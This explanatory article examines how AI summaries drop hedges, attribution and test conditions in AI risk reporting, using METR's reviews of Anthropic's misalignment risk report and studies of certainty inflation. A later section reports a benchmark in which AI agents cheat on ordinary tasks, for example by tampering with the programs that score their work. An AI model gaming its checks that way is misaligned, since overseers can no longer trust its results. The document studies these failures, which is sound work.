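# How well language model summaries preserve hedging, attribution and uncertainty in AI risk reporting

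## What a summary of an AI risk report has to carry over

Summarization condenses a long text into a shorter one that keeps the important information. Language models can do this well without special training, but people still do it better in some respects. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate summaries of news, science and European law. The human-written summaries beat those of five recent models on informativeness and agreement with the source, though some of the models wrote more smoothly. The paper disputes some researchers' claim that summarization is a solved problem.

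The term *AI risk report* covers any text that reports evidence, claims or forecasts about harm from AI, such as a news story, an evaluation, a legal complaint or a company document. Plain assertions are rare in such texts. More often, a named organization makes a claim, with a stated degree of confidence, about a test it ran under stated conditions. A *summarizer*, meaning a language model asked to condense or restate one or more texts, therefore has to preserve who made the claim, how confident they were and the test conditions, as well as the main point. No published study seems to have directly measured how well summarizers do this with AI risk reports. The nearest measurements come from science, medicine, parliamentary debates and general news.

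### One finding, six parts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes assessments of the catastrophic risks its own models pose. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in February. Most of the news coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

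METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. The reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to alignment training, which developers use to try to make a model behave as they intend. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

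The main finding comes apart as follows:

- the claim: the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low;
- who made it first: Anthropic, about its own models;
- who assessed it: METR, from outside the company;
- the hedge: "best guess";
- the date: July 2026 (Anthropic's report covers the period to 15 July, and chiefly two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that the company calls Model 2);
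- the reason: limited capabilities, more than safeguards or training.

A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false, considered separately from who makes it and how firmly. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A *scope condition* is a part of a claim that limits where it holds, such as the date, the model tested, the test setting or any assumptions. *Attribution* is the wording that tells a reader who makes a claim, such as "the complaint alleges". METR's finding has two layers of attribution because METR was judging a statement Anthropic had already made.

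The conditions of the review affect how much weight its finding deserves. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Three summaries that are nearly right

Suppose three summarizers each get one sentence for this finding. The sentences are invented.

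1. METR confirmed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, because of the models' limited capabilities more than any safeguards.
2. Catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026, because of the models' limited capabilities more than any safeguards.
3. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rightly called catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026.

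The word "confirmed" removes the hedge, so a reader will think METR settled the matter, when it gave a best guess and criticized the evidence. This is *certainty inflation*, where a summary states a claim with more certainty than its source does. The reverse, *certainty deflation*, would be something like "METR could not exclude that the risk was low".

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the shift in certainty as δ = c(output) − c(source), where c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inflation means δ > 0. Because c cannot be measured directly, they estimate δ by asking an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a human rater, which of two passages sounds more certain.

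The summary that begins "Catastrophic risk" keeps a hedge but names neither speaker. This is *attribution loss*, in which a summary states a claim without saying who made it. The reader can no longer see that the company that built the models also produced the rating, or that the outside check relied on the company's own document. Two related errors keep an attribution but get it wrong. *Misattribution* credits the claim to the wrong speaker, as in "METR rated the risk low in its August report". *Source merging* combines claims from several speakers into a statement that none of them made. An example would be "Anthropic and METR agree that limited capabilities, rather than safeguards, keep the risk low", since Anthropic's argument relies partly on the claim that its safeguards are likely to mitigate harm.

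The sentence about METR's best guess is the hardest to fault because everything in it is correct, but it omits the reason the risk is low, which determines how long the finding remains valid. If the risk is low because of limited capabilities, the finding weakens with each more capable model, whereas a finding based on safeguards might still apply to the next model if the safeguards remained adequate. A reader who never sees the reason will probably assume that the safeguards work, and METR's reasoning gives that assumption little support.

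Real summaries often lose several parts at once. One human-written example is a section heading in Mowshowitz's (2026) newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". It is fair as a heading for a longer discussion, since it keeps the reservation about method. But "affirms" is firmer than "best guess", the present tense replaces a date in July, and the heading has no room for the reason.

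The news aggregator PulseAugur published a machine-written summary of an earlier METR review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary, which PulseAugur credits to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, METR "generally agrees" with Anthropic that the risk is low. In the headline, METR finds the risk low, and Anthropic appears only as the model's maker.

Scope conditions are especially important here because METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk claims in 2026 and reached similar-sounding verdicts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from a model automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it and would likely have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its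 own evaluations. "METR agrees with Anthropic" is an accurate summary of that review, but it omits that METR found the report's evidence inadequate and relied on later evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the same August document as the October misalignment review, but a different section. METR agreed that the risk was low and added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time it had extensive non-public data. A summarizer given both reviews could easily combine the access from November with the finding from October and write that METR, after a high-access assessment, agreed that misalignment risk was low.

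### Kinds of uncertainty

"Best guess" is the writer's own hedge, the easiest kind to spot. Belem and colleagues list the usual forms: words such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", and source attributions such as "according to". They include attribution because it also signals how settled a claim is. It still helps to separate attribution from hedging, because a summary can preserve one and lose the other, as the invented examples do.

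A hedge in a quoted claim is harder to handle because it belongs to the source, not the writer. Anthropic, for example, considers it "very unlikely" that its models have unknown severe pervasive misalignment, meaning a serious fault that shows up across many situations and that nobody has detected. It supports this with four narrower claims that it holds less confidently, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion can be stronger than any of these claims because several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they do not share a weakness. A summarizer that applies "somewhat unlikely" to the conclusion understates Anthropic's certainty, and one that applies "very unlikely" to a single supporting claim overstates it. A summary also has to keep the word "somewhat", since Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely" to be mitigated,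 but harm from the unknown pervasive kind only "somewhat likely".

In METR's assessment of Anthropic, "low" describes the size of the risk, and "best guess" describes how confident METR is that the risk is low. Replacing "low" with "very low" would change the claim METR agreed to but not its stated confidence.

Numerical ranges can express uncertainty, as hedging words do. Belem and colleagues found that their LLM judge tracked the average human opinion better than an earlier automatic classifier did, by 0.16 on a correlation scale, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.25. A summary that leaves out the interval makes 0.16 look exact, and readers can't tell from the wording that anything is missing. Other ranges describe variation across cases and have little to do with uncertainty. The same paper's abstract gives the share of outputs with altered certainty as "up to 75%", which is the worst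 result for any model on any task; the five models' averages ran from 30% to 49%. A summary that left out "up to" would greatly overstate how often certainty changed.

When two sources disagree, each may be quite sure of its position and use no hedges, so only a reader who has both texts can see the uncertainty. In its February report, Anthropic relied in part on a survey of how people used its model. METR replied that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things. A summarizer can lose the disagreement by reporting only one side, or by inventing a midpoint that neither party holds, such as "experts consider the risk low to moderate".

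### Faithfulness, truth and confidence

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. According to the May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative when summarizing its survey. A faithful summary of Anthropic's section would repeat the miscount, while a summary that corrected it without saying so would be right about the survey but unfaithful to the report.

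Conversely, a paraphrase can be true but unfaithful to its source. Belem and colleagues gave a language model a sentence from a chest X-ray report in which the radiologist offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. The model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. That may have been correct, but the radiologist had offered it only as a possibility.

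Researchers often test a summary's faithfulness by checking whether the source *entails* it, meaning that if the source is true, the summary must be too. "METR's best guess was that the risk was low" does not entail "the risk was low", so the test should catch a dropped hedge. But the full finding does entail the invented summary that leaves out the reason, so a summary can pass the test and still mislead by omission. This is one of several gaps in the automatic measures.

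Liu and colleagues found that human-written summaries of science papers scored below the average of five models when checked against the source alone, but scored better when the same claims were checked against outside knowledge. They think this is because human writers more often add background on purpose, while models more often make things up, and both count as errors when a summary is checked only against its source. In a summary of a risk report, useful background might be a clause explaining what METR is, which does no harm as long as the reader can tell that it did not come from the review.

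The uncertainty expressed in a report is different from a model's confidence in its own answers. A model has good *calibration* if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Asked whether the risk from Anthropic's models was low, a summarizer might reply that it is 90% sure, but that figure describes its own belief, while "best guess" describes METR's. A well-calibrated model could still overstate METR's certainty, and a cautious one could put a hedge in the wrong place. For example, "METR may have agreed with Anthropic" is wrong because METR did agree, and the doubt was about the risk.

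### How summaries are made, and which words go

In the simplest case, a model summarizes a single document and has to keep the hedges of its writer and of anyone the writer quotes. When it summarizes several documents (PulseAugur's item drew on two sources), it also has to keep track of who said what and decide how to handle conflicting claims.

AI assistants that search the web add another step, because they select pages and then write an answer from them, which the user may not think of as a summary. Some of those pages will themselves be summaries of the original report and may already have dropped its hedges. Repeated rewriting can also increase expressed certainty, which kept rising over successive paraphrases of the medical texts that Belem and colleagues used.

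The text has to get shorter at every stage. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. METR's main finding about the report's misalignment section takes around forty words with all six parts included, and "METR agrees the risk is low" takes six. Removing "risk" or "low" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but removing the hedge, the date and the reason still leaves a grammatical sentence. These optional words are the natural ones to cut when space is short, and in a risk report they contain most of the qualification.

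The need to be brief cannot fully explain why models change how certain a finding sounds. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase single sentences of scientific findings, which gave them little reason to shorten anything, and the expressed certainty still shifted in 37.5% to 64% of outputs, depending on the model. The human summaries that Liu and colleagues studied were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, yet raters found them more faithful. None of these texts was an AI risk report, but the human summaries suggest that a summarizer short of space does better to leave out a lesser finding than to trim the main finding down to its bare claim.

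## How hedged claims become firm ones

Human writers made tentative findings sound settled long before language models wrote summaries. Drawing on three studies, including Sumner and colleagues' 2016 study of exaggeration in press releases and health news, Belem and colleagues estimate that around 30% of scientific findings become firmer as they pass through the media. Because people do this too, the important questions about a model are how often it makes claims firmer, by how much, and whether it errs mostly in one direction.

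An early study of this question gave an unclear answer. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a personal blog. They then had GPT-4 label the expressions of uncertainty in both the articles and the summaries, and matched each labelled passage in a summary to the most similar part of the article. The summaries contained fewer labels than the articles (632 versus 1,425), but they were also less than a quarter as long, so the density of labels rose from about 1.5 to about 2.7 per hundred words.

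However, much of that language did not match the source. About a third of the labels in the summaries had no counterpart of the same kind in the matching passage, and the summaries kept only about half the labels in the passages they drew on. The labels are also rough. Some mark phrases such as "have to", which is hardly a hedge, and linguists who checked two further articles put GPT-4's accuracy at 80%. Even perfect labels would not show whether a particular claim became firmer, because that requires comparing the claim in the source and in the summary.

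### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues make that comparison with δ, the certainty of the rewrite minus the certainty of the source. Over many pairs of texts they compute a rate of certainty distortion:

CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs)

CD↑ counts only the pairs where certainty rose, and CD↓ only those where it fell. The rate does not depend on the size of the change, so a rewrite that turns "may cause" into "causes" counts the same as one that turns "suggests" into "indicates", provided the judge detects both.

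The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the two texts labelled only as Text A and Text B. It first writes out what makes each one sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". LLM judges tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ask twice, with the order reversed. If the two answers agree on which text is firmer but not on how much firmer, the milder answer stands. If they name opposite texts, the pair counts as a tie, which happened for 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and task. The researchers used a stronger model to settle these contradictions, but it contradicted itself on about a third of them.

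To check whether the judge's ratings resemble people's, the researchers recruited 138 people online and excluded nine who failed quality checks. The other 129 rated pairs on the same five-point scale and often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's α was about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Because the raters agreed so little, no single rater can set the standard. The researchers instead measured how closely each rater's ordering of the pairs matched the average of the other raters' scores. On Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, the average rater scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The judge is therefore a better guide than a random reader to how readers in general will take a sentence, though it is still far from precise.

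A separate test gives some idea of how often the judge errs. The researchers had other models edit scientific findings to sound firmer, softer or equally certain, and tried an earlier version of the judge that could answer only "Text A", "Text B" or "Tie". It recognized 99 of 100 softened findings and 91 of 100 firmed ones. Of 100 findings meant to stay equally certain, it called nine firmer and four softer, and gave inconsistent answers on 25. Some of those edits may have changed the certainty, since human annotators also struggled to agree on them. Still, errors like these could account for most of a distortion rate in the low teens, but not most of a 60% rate.

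### What five models did to single sentences

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which a classifier had marked as uncertain. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each finding as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. The percentages below are the shares of outputs that became more or less certain. The last two columns give the number of increases in certainty for every decrease.

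| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
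| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both roughly equally often. On X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano made three increases for every decrease.

Some of the changes are easy to spot without a judge. One study concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its paraphrase that they "significantly reduced" it, turning an expectation into a result. Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

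Most of these shifts in certainty are slight. When Belem and colleagues count only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the rate for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8 to one. An older classifier, which scores each text separately, also gives lower rates than the judge, from 29% to 42% for the same news task. The evidence that models tend to inflate certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they do so. In a risk report, changing "METR's best guess" to "METR believes" would probably be a slight shift and changing it to "METR confirmed" a clear one, but the headline rate counts both equally.

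A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than a firm one does, so some imbalance is inevitable. To allow for this, the researchers ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared how often models raised the certainty of the bottom quarter with how often they lowered that of the top quarter. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered that of only 20% to 50% of the most certain. The figure for the least certain sentences is more relevant to AI risk reports, because their main findings tend to be hedged. Averages over all sentences probably understate how often summaries make those findings firmer.

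Shortening explains part of the effect, because hedges take up words and shorter outputs were more likely to sound firmer. But news rewriting still inflated certainty after the researchers controlled for length. Even among outputs within one word of their source's length, several models made claims firmer in about half of their news rewrites.

The same judge found a shift in 23.9% of the news sentences that human journalists had written about these findings, about half the rate of the best model. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. The models worked from a single sentence and a one-line instruction, while the journalists could read the rest of the paper and had editors and readers to satisfy. The dataset also kept only news sentences that annotators had scored as closely matching the finding, so some badly exaggerated ones may have been excluded. A fair test would give people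 and models the same sentence and the same request, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

### Retelling, larger models and longer texts

News about AI often goes through several rewrites before a reader sees it. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own previous output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but changes to X-ray sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed flat for all the models. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present".

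A possible reason is that the X-ray sentences contained more hedges (4.84 per hundred words, against 1.54 in the scientific findings), so a paraphrase that weakened one often left another for the next paraphrase to weaken. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. If it is right, a risk assessment with several qualifications ("best guess", "somewhat unlikely") should change more like the X-ray reports, and a fifth-hand version should be firmer than a second-hand one. However, each chain used a single model, while real chains mix different models with human editors, who may put a hedge back.

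Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving certainty. For cost reasons, the researchers tested them only on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. In news rewriting, the share of outputs whose certainty shifted fell from 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7. It fell from 75% to 70% between two Gemini models, but the share that became firmer did not fall. The GPT-5.4 models stayed between 40% and 46%, but the direction of the shifts changed. The smallest version raised certainty slightly more often than it lowered it, while the full GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% of cases and lowered it in 31%. Size made no consistent difference in X-ray paraphrasing.

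Because people usually ask for summaries of texts longer than a sentence, Belem and colleagues also had the five original models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have written them, and summarize each in one sentence. The judge listed the claims that source and output had in common and compared the certainty of each. It found shifts in 15% to 25% of them. This was a lower rate than for single sentences, but the shifts were much more heavily toward greater certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In full X-ray reports, the rate of shifts was only 2% to 5%.

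The study's work on abstracts comes closest to summarizing an AI risk report, but it also has the weakest measurement. Nobody has checked the judge used for the abstracts against human raters or on texts with known changes. The judge also skips any claim that a summary leaves out, so a summary could score well by dropping the most heavily hedged findings.

### Hedges in hospital notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual hedges instead of judging how certain a whole sentence sounds. They collected 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and wrote a rule-based program to find pairs consisting of a cue and its target. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is "pulmonary embolism" and the cue is "cannot be excluded". This produced 9,184 pairs, which the program sorted into five levels:

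- certain absent, as in "no evidence of": 3,233 pairs;
- probable, as in "likely": 2,147;
- possible, as in "may represent": 2,631;
- indeterminate, as in "unclear": 467;
- mentioned only as something to check, as in "rule out": 706.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b then wrote a short handoff summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The program searched both texts for the targets and checked what had happened to their cues.

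Without special prompting, 33% to 55% of the targets appeared in the output. Omitting a target is not in itself an error, since a summary has to leave things out. Of the targets that did appear, only 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty. Another 38% to 45% lost their uncertainty cue entirely, and Du and colleagues count these as definite assertions. A further 4% to 6% moved partway toward certainty, and 1% to 2% became less certain.

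These models appear to turn about two in five hedged diagnoses into definite ones, but there are several reasons to doubt that number.

Negations such as "no pneumonia", which are already firm statements, make up 35% of the pairs. The program's list of cues for absence includes "no", "negative for" and "absent", but it does not include "not". If a model rewrites "no pneumonia" for a patient as "you do not have pneumonia", the meaning is the same, but a program that searches with that list will find "pneumonia" without a cue and record a definite diagnosis. Du and colleagues do not explain exactly how their program determines the certainty of the output, so it may handle this case. If it doesn't, the errors would be most common in the patient versions, where "you do not have" is the natural wording. Those versions did score worse than the clinician summaries for every model.

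Miscounted negations could change the results a lot. In the clinician summaries by gpt-oss-120b, the reported share of definite assertions is 38%. Assuming that negations survive in summaries as often as other claims, the model firmed up about 58% of the claims that really were hedged if the program scored every negation correctly, and about 4% if the program miscounted them all. Neither extreme is likely. A breakdown by level would narrow the range considerably, but the paper gives its rewriting results only for all five levels together.

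The rules have other weaknesses. "Possible" and "could be" appear in the word lists for two different levels. Two of the authors checked 891 of the extracted pairs and found 82% correct. The four outcomes (same level, definite, partly firmer, more hedged) should account for every target that survives, but they add up to between 84% and 92%, and the paper does not explain the remainder. The small figure for added hedging also leaves out cases where a model adds "possible" to a firm diagnosis, because none of the five levels covers a condition that the doctor states outright is present.

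The result still deserves some weight, because an instruction to keep hedged statements hedged lowered the share of definite assertions by 5 to 17 percentage points, which suggests that some of the firming is genuine. Belem and colleagues also found that their models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences. That is below two in five, but paraphrasing one sentence is easier than condensing a whole document. The lower figure is safer to apply to other subjects because people have checked the judge that produced it, though only on scientific findings.

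### When rewriting adds caution

Not every study finds that summaries become more assertive. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarized the transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about medicine. Conversational hedges such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder" fell from about 4.6 per hundred words to 0.9. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily" became more common but reached only 0.5 per hundred words. Measured with a standard psychological dictionary, the summaries used fewer tentative words and fewer words of certainty than the transcripts.

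Many of the lost hedges were probably filler, since people say "kind of" without meaning to weaken a claim, and word rates cannot show what happened to any one claim. But the summaries did affect another model judging whether the videos were accurate or misleading. It mistook one of the 64 misleading videos for an accurate one when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. The researchers think the summaries made the videos look more coherent and authoritative. Something similar could happen when a model summarizes a podcast in which a researcher thinks aloud about AI risk. "I kind of feel it might" could become "it is possible that", which is still a hedge but sounds like a considered assessment.

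OpenAI's recent models provide a sharper counterexample. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. An LLM judge then marked every qualification that the original paragraph didn't support and checked how each original claim had changed. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. In paragraphs that analysed results, it added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per hundred words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% of the claims and retracted almost none.

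This certainty deflation depended on the request. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review led GPT-6 Astra to add about 80% as many as the request about peer review did. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers and found most of its retractions justified but most of the added qualifications redundant.

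Whether a model inflates certainty depends on the prompt. Most models do it when asked to paraphrase, write news or summarize an abstract. But a model asked to summarize a risk report in a way that an expert could not fault may understate the report's certainty and add doubts that the report never raised.

### Possible causes

Nobody has established why certainty shifts, but the experiments weaken some obvious explanations, including that models fail to recognize hedges. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages, pointed to a target in each, and asked which of the five levels applied. It answered correctly 78% of the time, which may be close to the best possible score because reviewers had accepted only 82% of the program's pairs. Its mistakes clustered between "probable" and "possible", as one would expect. Yet when the same model rewrote whole documents without special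 prompting, it kept the right level for only 39% to 46% of the surviving claims. Du and colleagues conclude that models can recognize uncertainty but do not prioritize preserving it over brevity and fluency. Problems with their count probably exaggerate the gap, but a model that simply failed to understand hedges would be unlikely to score 78%.

A model's own assessment of a claim does not seem to explain why it strengthens or softens that claim. Belem and colleagues asked models to assess scientific findings and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the shifts in the models' rewrites. The findings covered fields such as biology and psychology, and a model might behave differently with claims about its own developer.

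Randomness in word choice does not explain the pattern either. When the researchers made the models always choose the most likely next word, shifts became more common, and most of the additional shifts were inflations.

A better-supported explanation is that models learn habits from particular kinds of writing. When asked for a news sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen3 all turned "These studies provide evidence that" into a statement that researchers or scientists "have discovered" something. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the voice of the paper and shifted certainty least. But the models' rates were two to three times the journalists' 23.9%, which suggests that they weren't simply copying journalists. They also shifted certainty when asked only to paraphrase, with no change of genre. Four of the five shifted certainty less often when simplifying X-ray sentences for patients than when paraphrasing,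 even though simplifying might be expected to remove nuance. Genre probably explains why the models did worse on news than on paraphrasing, but it doesn't explain most of the shifts in paraphrases.

Training on human preferences, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly, could also explain why hedged claims become firm. If raters like decisive answers, the model learns to sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that a bias toward emphatic certainty appeared only after this stage and that the preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. But that study looked at models answering questions, where the certainty expressed is the model's own, not a source's. None of the studies here tested the explanation directly by having the same model rewrite hedged sentences before and after preference training.

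Liao and colleagues had two other models review the rewritten paragraphs, then review them again with only the unsupported qualifications removed. The scores dropped by an average of 0.82 points out of ten. By contrast, four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's qualified versions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain. Training models on scores from AI reviewers like these would therefore encourage more hedging, while training them on ordinary readers' ratings would encourage less. The preference explanation could be right about the mechanism without implying that every model will inflate claims.

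Models also seem to use expressions of uncertainty inaccurately. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose the best phrase for each from a fixed scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The models' choices were usually consistent but often did not follow the order of the numbers, and the models were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was. This could explain why rewriting changes the level of certainty, but not why the changes tend to increase it.

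Finally, the firm claim may already be in the text that the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals. Hedging in abstracts may also be declining. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models and found that hedging words fell by 22.8%, while assertive words barely changed. Authors' use of models that remove caution could explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Many AI risk reports come from the same field. A summarizer that reads only the executive summary of such a report may repeat claims that are firmer than the body supports, and checking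 its output against the executive summary would not reveal the error.

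## How test conditions and limits drop out

A summary can broaden a claim even when it keeps every hedge or adds one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a clinical trial. Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3, "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. "Suggests" is softer than anything in the original sentence, but the summary omits the 90-day limit and the osteoarthritis, and turns a result about the patients in one trial into a general statement about two drugs.

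### A cheating rate and a forecast

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in early December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and the obvious short summary is "Grok 4.7 cheats half the time".

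That sentence turns a score on 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan's researchers wrote to measure a hazard, into a rate for whatever people ask the model to do. It drops no hedge, because the result had none. Even within the test, a model that always cheated in half the scenarios and never in the others would score about the same as one that cheated half the time in every scenario. Cheating also depends on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt explicitly forbade it and threatened failure.

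News reports have already described the tracker inaccurately. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system "in just 0.8% of scenarios". The tracker has 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of them would be a fifth of one scenario, so the figure only makes sense as a share of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) and the headline by Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, both call the tasks complex, but Gray Swan calls them ordinary. A reader could conclude that agents cheat only when the work is hard.

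Faisal's headline also makes a general claim about two companies that doesn't hold for one of their models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal's article gives the Opus 5 figure further down. Cawley's headline avoids the problem by referring to the companies' "newest" models.

Forecasts have a different kind of condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year they would agree if they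 ever did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, assuming the panel does agree, the year 2050.

The post's own heading drops the assumption. It reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and only the text below adds the condition. The difference is easy to estimate:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). They put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach the 62.5% needed for a 50% overall chance (0.5 ÷ 0.8) around 2057. This date is rough because it combines medians of separate answers. A summarizer could also pick up the wrong milestone, because a footnote in the same post defines it as beating "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

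### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often summaries broaden a result in this way. They collected 200 abstracts, half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Science* and *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, along with 100 full medical articles. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. The study began in January 2024 with four models. In March 2025 the researchers added six newer ones, which they tested only on the medical texts.

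They coded each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A *generic* is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached. One trial concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
- A present-tense claim extends a past result to now. In one study, caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. In ChatGPT's summary, it "does not significantly increase" them.
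- A recommendation turns a finding into advice. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

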